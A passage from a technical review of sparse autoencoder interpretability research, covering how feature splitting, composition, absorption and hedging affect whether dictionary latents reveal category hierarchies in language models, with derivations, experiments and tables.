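The dictionary with the lowest loss has no "bird" latent, although both activations have a large "bird" component. Training a TopK SAE that keeps one latent per token would also favour the last dictionary, because that dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly.

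*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting is probably not evidence that networks fail to represent hierarchies. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation. A large dictionary may have latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general, even if the general category is what affects the model's behaviour.

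Feature splitting is not evidence for a hierarchy either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Makelov and colleagues used an artificial dataset generated from features with no finer levels to find. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 Small, they found a two-valued attribute spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. The review found no study showing that these latents do different jobs in the model.

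### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with k-sparse probes that predict the first letter of a token. They added latents to the probe one at a time, up to 15, and counted a split when one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. One example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In an SAE on the first layer studied, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with an upper-case "L". Using two latents instead of one raised the probe's F1 sharply for the letter L but barely changed it for N. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, the sparser ones had more splits.

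They chose the threshold of 0.03 by inspection, after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. The threshold limits how small a subclass the measure can detect. Suppose one latent fires on every member of a category except a share $s$, and never fires on anything else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is $1-s$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-s)}{2-s}.$$

If a second latent covers exactly the missing members, F1 rises to 1, a gain of $s/(2-s)$. This exceeds 0.03 only when $s$ is above about 6 percent. In a test list of 100 birds, a separate latent for 20 seabirds would count as a split, but one for three species of penguin would not. The result also depends on the list, since the same penguin latent could pass the threshold on a list of flightless birds.

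Chanin and colleagues do not consider a clean split a serious problem, because the resulting latents are easy to find and may be more useful than a single latent. Absorption, in which a category's latent remains but fails to fire on a few arbitrary members, is harder to notice.

### Combinations that look like subclasses

A narrow latent can also come from composition, where one latent represents a combination of independent concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that "blue" and "square" both fire on a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents even if the network itself keeps colour and shape separate.

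Splitting divides the inputs that one broad latent covers among several narrower ones, whereas composition produces a single latent for two features that occur together. A test that only checks which latents fire together cannot easily tell the two apart. Blue squares are a subclass of both squares and blue things, so the test would place "blue square" under "square" just as it places "robin" under "bird". A taxonomy built this way could include combinations that the network never treats as categories.

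Decoder directions can help distinguish composition from simple splitting. If "blue" and "square" have orthogonal directions of length 1, a latent that combines them equally has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. With simple splitting, the narrow latent would usually be close to only one broad latent. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that were close to several latents in a smaller one, as expected from composition.

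They made this comparison with a method they call SAE stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented most of that information, and they call it a reconstruction latent. They applied the method to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs.

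Testing every combination would take too much computation, so each latent in the larger SAE was classified by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if this similarity was below 0.7. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel relative to the smallest SAE, which has 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

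The cosine rule can misclassify compositions. An equal combination of three orthogonal latents has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even though it contains nothing new. These errors matter less for the main finding, that small SAEs lack some information entirely, because adding latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction. A category missing from a small SAE may therefore not be part of a broader latent either.

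### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries have smaller parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE treats each latent's direction as if it were an activation and reconstructs it from a few meta-latents. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four on average to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE.

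The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment, in which the parts of the Einstein latent included "physicist" and "German".

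Some of these parts correspond to a class the instance belongs to, since Einstein was a scientist and Android is an operating system. But electricity is a topic associated with Einstein, the capital E concerns spelling, and Android is not a city in California. The reconstruction multiplies every part's direction by a number and adds the results, so nothing in the sum marks "scientist" as the class to which Einstein belongs.

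The decompositions still carried a good deal of information about the original latents. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing their directions with the closest ordinary ones only slightly worsened the reconstruction after the encoder was retrained. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the original latents' directions, so the decompositions missed a large part of what distinguishes one latent from another.

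### Whether dictionaries can identify the model's units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units have no smaller parts). Their stitching experiments suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAEs suggest that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

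SAEs of the same size can learn different features even when their training setups are identical, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026). Suvorikova and colleagues also show that it can be unclear whether two dictionaries share a latent. One can compare the latents' decoder directions or their activations on the same tokens, but they prove that these measures can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have orthogonal directions and always fire together in proportion.

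In practice, the measures often agree. For pairs of GPT-2 latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that one measure accounted for 87 percent of the variance in the other. But splitting can make a match hard to find. Suvorikova and colleagues consider an idealised split in which each narrow latent copies the broad latent on its own part of the data. If $m$ is the broad latent's mean squared activation and $m_i$ is the portion that falls on part $i$, the activation similarity between the broad latent and narrow latent $i$ is

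$$\rho_i = \sqrt{m_i/m}.$$

If robins account for 1 percent of the "bird" latent's squared activation, the similarity is only 0.1. A search for latents with similar activations would probably miss the pair, even though "robin" activates only when "bird" does and has the same direction.

Categories could still be units of the model despite these results. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so their features differ because the dictionaries differ in size, not because the model's units changed. SAEs can also miss units that are known to exist. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs fitted to synthetic data in which some features occur only when others do. None recovered the full set of features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect.

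The meta-SAE result also doesn't show whether the model uses "Einstein" as a unit. Even if a direction is a sum of others, later layers can respond to it as a whole, for example to recall Einstein's date of birth. Researchers could test this with ablation, but not by decomposing the direction. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity setting, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as canonical than the latents they explain.

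Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of very specific features exists, which small dictionaries summarise with broader latents. The main alternative is that the model's units are general and large dictionaries combine them. Neither view alone fits the evidence from Leask and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries contained both new information and combinations of old latents. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

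Their argument does weaken the common inference that a model has "bird" as a unit because one dictionary contains a clean "bird" latent. In the geometry of Park and colleagues, the vector for "bird" is also the sum of the vector for "animal" and the vector from "animal" to "bird". Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, so choosing between them requires evidence about how the model uses the activation.

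### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what activates each of those latents, and a human rater judged whether any description was specific to the concept or a subset of it.

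Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE, which had 34 million latents, but found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not, although larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that are not permanently silent. The largest SAE had only about 12 million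 live latents, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The threshold was similar for all the groups, even though cities are individuals and the listed animals and foods are mostly kinds. The test therefore gives no sign that SAEs treat instances and subclasses differently once frequency is taken into account. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's training data or in Claude's was the relevant one, because the two were very similar. Their word counts also included some false matches, such as the verb "lead" counted as the element.

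The test is less informative about broad categories because, under the rater's rule, a latent for a subset of a concept counted as covering the whole concept. A latent for one breed could count as coverage of "dog", so a dictionary could score well without having a general latent for dogs.

The boroughs clearly show that a model can know something that has no matching latent, even in a very large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues note that a few broader latents can identify a concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City. A missing "bird" latent therefore does not show that the model lacks the category. "Bird" is a common word, so rarity probably does not explain the missing latent. The cases it would cover may instead have been split among latents for particular birds. Stronger evidence that the model lacks the category would be a failure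 to recover "bird" from many latents together, in dictionaries of several sizes, or from the raw activations with an ordinary probe.

The presence of an instance latent can be misleading too. Nearly all the strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent were on references to the bridge, and it also fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. It fired more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples, because most of the text this latent fires on has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. If the experimenter counts only strong activations as firing, the latent looks like an instance latent for the bridge, but if weak ones count too, it may be closer to a class latent for famous landmarks.

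### Why Paris and robin look alike

Even with a good threshold, firing patterns cannot separate instances from subclasses. An SAE never meets Paris or a robin, only tokens. Let $T(w)$ be the set of tokens on which an ideal latent for $w$ fires. Since every robin is a bird, an ideal "bird" latent fires wherever "robin" does. Since Paris is a city, an ideal "city" latent likewise fires wherever "Paris" does. This gives

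$$T(\text{robin}) \subseteq T(\text{bird}) \quad\text{and}\quad T(\text{Paris}) \subseteq T(\text{city}).$$

The first statement comes from a subclass relation and the second from an instance relation, but both have been reduced to one set of tokens containing another. Activation coverage is 100 percent in both cases. Looking for further latents below each one does not distinguish them either, because the San Francisco latent split into eleven even though the city has no subclasses.

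This translation can also bring back the false inference that Fido is a species, if a latent for species fires on the word "dog" and the "dog" latent fires on "Fido".

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they paired each latent with the most selective other latent that covered at least 70 percent of its tokens. When the broader latent fired on less than 1 percent of all tokens, 70 percent of the pairs counted as hypernyms in a held-out test. Their examples include latents for Reuters and CNN under a latent for news media. Reuters and CNN are particular organisations, so they would be instances in WordNet, but the method records them as subclasses. The method also misses pairs that people would expect. For example, latents for weekdays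 often fell outside the latent for "time".

Matching latents by their descriptions causes a different confusion. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool that compares concept words with machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Across the model's layers, a search for "fox", the class of animals, kept returning latents related to Fox News, a particular news channel. An experimenter who relied on such matches to find the "fox" latent could conclude that the SAE fails to place foxes under animals.

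### Latents for entities the model recognises

Another approach would be to look for a latent that fires on named individuals of any class. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found latents close to this while studying why models invent facts. They asked Gemma 2 models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

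For each latent, they measured how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names. Its separation score for known entities is

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names on which the latent fires. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction. To find latents that work across types, they took each latent's lowest score over the four types and chose the latent for which this minimum was highest. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

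The best latents were in the middle layers, with scores peaking around layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B. The known-entity latent fires on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and the film title "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity latent fires on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men". In a further check, the unknown-entity latents fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

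The latents also affected the models' behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, an unknown entity. The steering was strong, about twice the length of the activation, but they compared it with steering along ten random latents. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

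These latents fire across all four entity types, so they do not represent a single category, such as players or cities, or a particular entity. They are evidence that an SAE can find a property shared by instances of very different classes. That property seems to be whether the model can recall facts about the name, rather than whether the name refers to an individual. The experiment cannot separate the two because all the entities tested were named individuals. A test with ordinary class names could, by checking whether the known-entity latent also fires on "robin" and the unknown-entity latent on an invented bird species.

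## How training mixes parent and child features: absorption and hedging

Feature absorption can leave an SAE with a latent that appears to represent animals but never fires on dogs. With feature hedging, the latent fires on all animals, but its direction also contains part of another concept. Both faults lower the training loss, so training for longer does not remove them.

### Why an "animal" latent can skip dogs

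Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as orthogonal unit vectors $f_a$ and $f_d$. "Animal" is active on 25 percent of tokens, and "dog" is active on 5 percent, always together with "animal". The activation is therefore $f_a$ on 20 percent of tokens, $f_a + f_d$ on 5 percent and zero on the rest.

A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs all of these perfectly. Its expected L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

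$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30.$$

Alternatively, the "dog" latent can have the direction $(f_a + f_d)/\sqrt{2}$, while the encoder keeps the "animal" latent at zero whenever "dog" is active. A single latent with the value $\sqrt{2}$ then reconstructs a dog token perfectly, and the penalty is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27.$$

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss. In that dictionary, the "animal" latent fires on 20 of every 25 animal tokens, so its recall falls to 80 percent while its precision stays at 100 percent.

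The gap grows with the number of child features. With four kinds of animal, each appearing on a separate 5 percent of tokens, absorption lowers the penalty from 0.45 to 0.33 and reduces the recall of "animal" to 20 percent. If the kinds covered every animal token, the "animal" latent would never fire, as happened to "bird" in the earlier example with robins and penguins.

A child feature can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent. Since common concepts are more likely to have their own latent, an "animal" latent should be more likely to miss dogs and cats than okapis. An experimenter who tested only a few familiar animals could wrongly conclude that the SAE has no latent for the category.

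Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They describe the amount of absorption by a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The parent latent's encoder direction is $f_a - \delta f_d$, and the child latent's decoder direction is $f_d + \delta f_a$. The other two directions stay at $f_a$ and $f_d$. On a dog token the parent latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

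$$(1-\delta) f_a + (f_d + \delta f_a) = f_a + f_d,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are active and $p_{\text{alone}}$ the probability that only the parent is, the expected L1 penalty is

$$p_{\text{alone}} + p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta).$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so it is lowest at full absorption. In the example it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. It would fall only to 0.27 if the child's decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, but the proof lets it grow longer. With the length fixed, the penalty on a dog token is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof explains why training would move from separate latents towards absorption, but it compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it doesn't establish that full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries.

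Chanin and colleagues found the same result with artificial data. They built activations from four orthogonal features, one active on 25 percent of inputs and three on 5 percent each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare feature could occur only together with the common one, the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing when the rare feature was active. The two independent features were unaffected.

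In this experiment, only the parent latent's encoder had changed, and its decoder direction was still exactly right. Comparing that direction with a known "animal" direction would therefore not reveal the gap.

Absorption does not require an L1 penalty or a strict hierarchy. It also appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, where another latent can fire in place of the parent latent. When 5 percent of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still fired on inputs containing both, but with a value of 0.67 instead of 1.

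### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, where each word's correct label is certain. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:", and studied the activation at that word. They also trained an ordinary probe for each letter. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had single latents that matched the probes.

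In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", so a person reading its top examples would label it "short" and have no reason to connect it with spelling.

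The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

Ablation showed that the model uses this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the logit of the correct letter, relative to the mean of the wrong ones, by more than 6. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The effect therefore comes from the part of latent 1085 that points towards "starts with S", rather than from whatever else it represents about "short". The model has the first-letter information, but the SAE reconstructs it with a latent that researchers would be unlikely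 to check.

The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, the model often gave the new letter. But the edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could contribute, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but the experiment did not test this.

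### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues followed four steps for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latent, or several if it has split, using k-sparse probes and the F1 threshold of 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate the total from those.
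3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. The cosine and ablation thresholds also come from inspecting examples. Chanin and colleagues expect any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any ablation threshold between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about equally well.

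They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with wider dictionaries or a lower L0. This fits the derivation, since a wider dictionary has more child latents and a lower L0 means a stronger penalty for firing the parent as well.

The measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses tokens on which several latents share the parent's direction, and tokens on which the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention moves information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word has little effect, whether or not absorption is present.

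*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses a version without ablation. It relies on how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. If $d$ is the probe direction, $a$ the activation and $\hat{a}_j$ the part of the reconstruction that comes from latent $j$, the latent's share is

$$\frac{\hat{a}_j \cdot d}{a \cdot d}.$$

This works at any layer, but gives no evidence that the model uses the direction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six other measures from the same set. The audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure, so there is no comparable estimate of its noise.

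Zhang and colleagues applied the projection version to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, requiring a share of at least 40 percent. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was 22 to 32 percent at an L0 of 20 to 40. In every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, it was at most 2.4 percent. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU never exceeded 7.8 percent, but at an L0 below about 50, their main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the tokens they missed. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that an SAE has no proper latent for the category, so it is safer to report recall alongside it.

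### Whether the absorbing latent is a child

Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption involves a parent and its child. In one small TopK SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Another latent, which absorbed 306 of them, fires on 4,379 tokens. Only 56 percent of those start with S, and the rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "estanding" and "isStatic". The main latent is also broader than its label, and seems to represent an "s" near the start of a word. The two concepts overlap on words that start with "st", where the SAE uses the "st" latent, but neither concept contains the other.

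They found 7,067 absorbing latents, and almost none had a token set that contained, or was contained in, its parent latent's. This result is partly automatic, because if a latent replaces its parent on most of its own tokens, the parent does not activate on those tokens and its set cannot contain the latent's. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter in question, which is stronger evidence that an absorbing latent need not represent a subclass of the category it absorbs. A taxonomy that treated every absorbing latent as a child would therefore contain many false parent-child pairs.

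The cause also looks less clear-cut in real TopK SAEs than in the toy model, where the parent latent fails to fire because its encoder subtracts the child's direction. When only 20 latents could fire, the parent's encoder sum was still positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where a child latent fired without it. The parent didn't fire on those tokens because it ranked below the 20 strongest latents.

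### First letters are not a taxonomy

All these rates are about spelling, so they cannot be carried over to categories. Starting with S does not make "short" a kind of S, and a word's first letter is unrelated to its meaning. Words that share a first letter have little else in common, whereas dogs and cats share many properties besides being animals.

The literature often explains absorption with semantic examples. *SAEBench* pairs India with Asia, pig with mammal, and red with colour, although India is a part of Asia and not a kind of Asia. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit. These examples are illustrations rather than measured results.

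Zhang and colleagues come closer to a semantic test. They wrote 16 lists of English words, including weekdays, months, cities and countries, and placed many of them in four broader groups: time, number, place and person. For each list and each group, they looked for the latent that fired on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70 percent of the words. The latent for a list fell properly inside the latent for its group in only 12 percent of cases. In 60 percent of cases the two were not nested, compared with 13 percent when random words from the group replaced the words in the list.

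This is not an absorption rate, and absorption probably explains little of it. Across all the pairs they tested, most of which concerned spelling, the broad latent usually fired on most of the narrower concept. The nesting failed because the narrower concept's own latent also fired on many tokens outside the broad one. The method also misses some absorption, because a latent that has lost more than 30 percent of its category to absorption could not be chosen as the broad latent.

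A direct test could follow the same steps as the one for letters. An experimenter would train a probe for "animal", collect the nouns that the probe classifies correctly but on which the "animal" latent does not fire, and ablate the latents that fire in a prompt such as "A dog is a kind of". Removing the probe direction would matter even more here, because ablating a "dog" latent might weaken the answer "animal" only because it removes the information that the sentence is about a dog. If the effect disappeared once the "animal" direction was removed from the latent, absorption would be the better explanation.

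### Hedging in a dictionary that is too small

Absorption requires a latent for the child. When the dictionary has no room for one, the parent latent mixes in some of the child feature, which is called hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on two features with the same frequencies as "animal" and "dog" in the example above. The latent became a mixture of the two, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

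A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose the latent uses one direction of length 1 for both encoding and decoding, with a component $c$ along "animal" and $s$ along "dog". Its squared error is $s^2$ on an animal that is not a dog, and $1 - 2cs$ on a dog. The expected error is

$$0.20\,s^2 + 0.05\,(1 - 2cs).$$

A pure "animal" latent has $s = 0$ and an expected error of 0.050. Adding a little "dog" noticeably improves the reconstruction of dogs but hardly affects that of other animals, because $s^2$ is tiny when $s$ is small. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $s/c \approx 0.24$.

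The mixed latent has a value of 1.20 on dogs and 0.97 on other animals. It adds some of the "dog" direction to the reconstruction of a cat. A stronger sparsity penalty does not fix this, because the latent fires on exactly the same tokens as a pure "animal" latent would. The table compares absorption and hedging in the running example.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | animal and dog | one |
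| Part of the loss that favours it | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Value of the "animal" latent on a dog | 0 | 1.20 |
| Recall of the "animal" latent | 80% | 100% |
| Decoder direction of the "animal" latent | correct | contains some "dog" |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |

Any correlation between features can cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. When the two features were somewhat more likely to occur together, the single latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When they were less likely to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the feature that had no latent, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in each case.

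In a narrow dictionary, a "bird" latent could contain part of the "nest" feature, because texts about birds often mention nests. It might then respond to the word "nest". It would still pass a test of recall on birds, so finding the problem would require testing it on related words that are not birds.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained a copy on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. Absorption would change the encoder instead. The hedging degree is the average change in the old decoder directions along the new ones, minus the change along random directions.

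On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. The decline with dictionary size is better evidence of hedging than the nonzero value at 65,536, because random directions could be too easy a baseline. Trained latents tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and ordinary drift during training may also follow those directions.

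In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent responded to CSS files, which set the style of a web page, in HTML code. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in links to such files. The researchers describe the relationship as hierarchical because "rel" can link several things, including CSS files. But a CSS file is not a kind of "rel", so hedging between two latents is no better evidence of a subclass relation than absorption is.

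A wider dictionary reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption, and a narrower one does the reverse. The same trade-off applies to SAEs trained with small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to protect the broad latents.

### Hedging from the wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five artificial features, of which two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained part of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative part.

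The cause is again the reconstruction error. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one, with its mixed latents, had 2.73. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle on it from any starting point. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

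An L0 that was too high also produced mixed latents, but many of the others were still correct, whereas an L0 that was too low degraded every latent. An SAE learned the correct features when its L0 started high and was lowered to the right value, but it never fully learned them when its L0 started too low.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, averaged over all pairs of latents, since latents that contain parts of the same features will overlap. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes on more than 100 tasks also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

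The value of 200 is only a rough guide, because for one layer of Gemma the average similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. The probing tasks are better evidence. Chanin found this kind of probing to be the most reliable measure in the audit, although it had trouble separating similar SAEs. Single latents for first letters had their best F1 at a much lower L0, about 25 to 100 depending on the layer, and the best value differed from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, in which case no single setting would suit both "animal" and "dog".

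L0 also affects whether a dictionary appears to contain a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. They counted a letter's main latents as parents, and any other latent as a child if at least half of its tokens belonged to that letter. The figures are averages over the letters.

| L0 | Activation coverage | Tokens where only a child fires | Precision of the main latent | F1 of the main latent |
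|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 40, absorption hides many of the parent-child pairs. At an L0 of 640, the pairs look almost perfect, but the main latent for one letter fires on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. It therefore covers the child latents mainly because it fires on so many other tokens.

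## When one feature counts as a subclass of another

Researchers usually look for parent and child latents by measuring activation coverage, because it gives them a way to quantify the subclass relation. An ideal "bird" latent fires only where an ideal "animal" latent does, but researchers have to infer the subclass relation from nested sets of tokens, which is a much weaker inference than the reverse.

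### Counting shared firings

The activation coverage of latent $c$ by latent $p$ is $P(p \text{ fires} \mid c \text{ fires})$, and $p$ counts as the parent of $c$ if this coverage exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use 70 percent, and Grandien and colleagues use 90 percent for a weighted version.

Suppose a "robin" latent fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens. The table compares three candidate parents, using invented counts that make birds more common than they are in ordinary text. The last column gives the expected coverage if the robin latent and the candidate parent fired independently.

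| Candidate parent | Tokens on which it fires | Shared with "robin" | Coverage | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 50 | 9 | 90% | 5% |
| garden | 40 | 6 | 60% | 4% |
| a dense latent with no clear meaning | 200 | 10 | 100% | 20% |

Coverage depends on which latent is treated as the parent. "Robin" fires on only 9 of the 50 "bird" tokens, or 18 percent, so "bird" must be the parent. But the dense latent has the highest coverage. Dividing each coverage by its chance level would put "bird" first, with a ratio of 18 against 5 for the dense latent. This ratio can't replace coverage, though, because it is the same whichever latent is treated as the parent.

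A threshold also doesn't guarantee that subclasses chain together, as real ones do. Suppose an "animal" latent fires on 45 of the 50 "bird" tokens. It then covers 90 percent of "bird", just as "bird" covers 90 percent of "robin". But the five "bird" tokens that "animal" misses could all be robins, and it could also miss the robin that "bird" missed. It would then cover only 40 percent of "robin". Absorption produces this pattern because it concentrates the parent's misses on particular children.

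### Masked cosine similarity and graphs of latents

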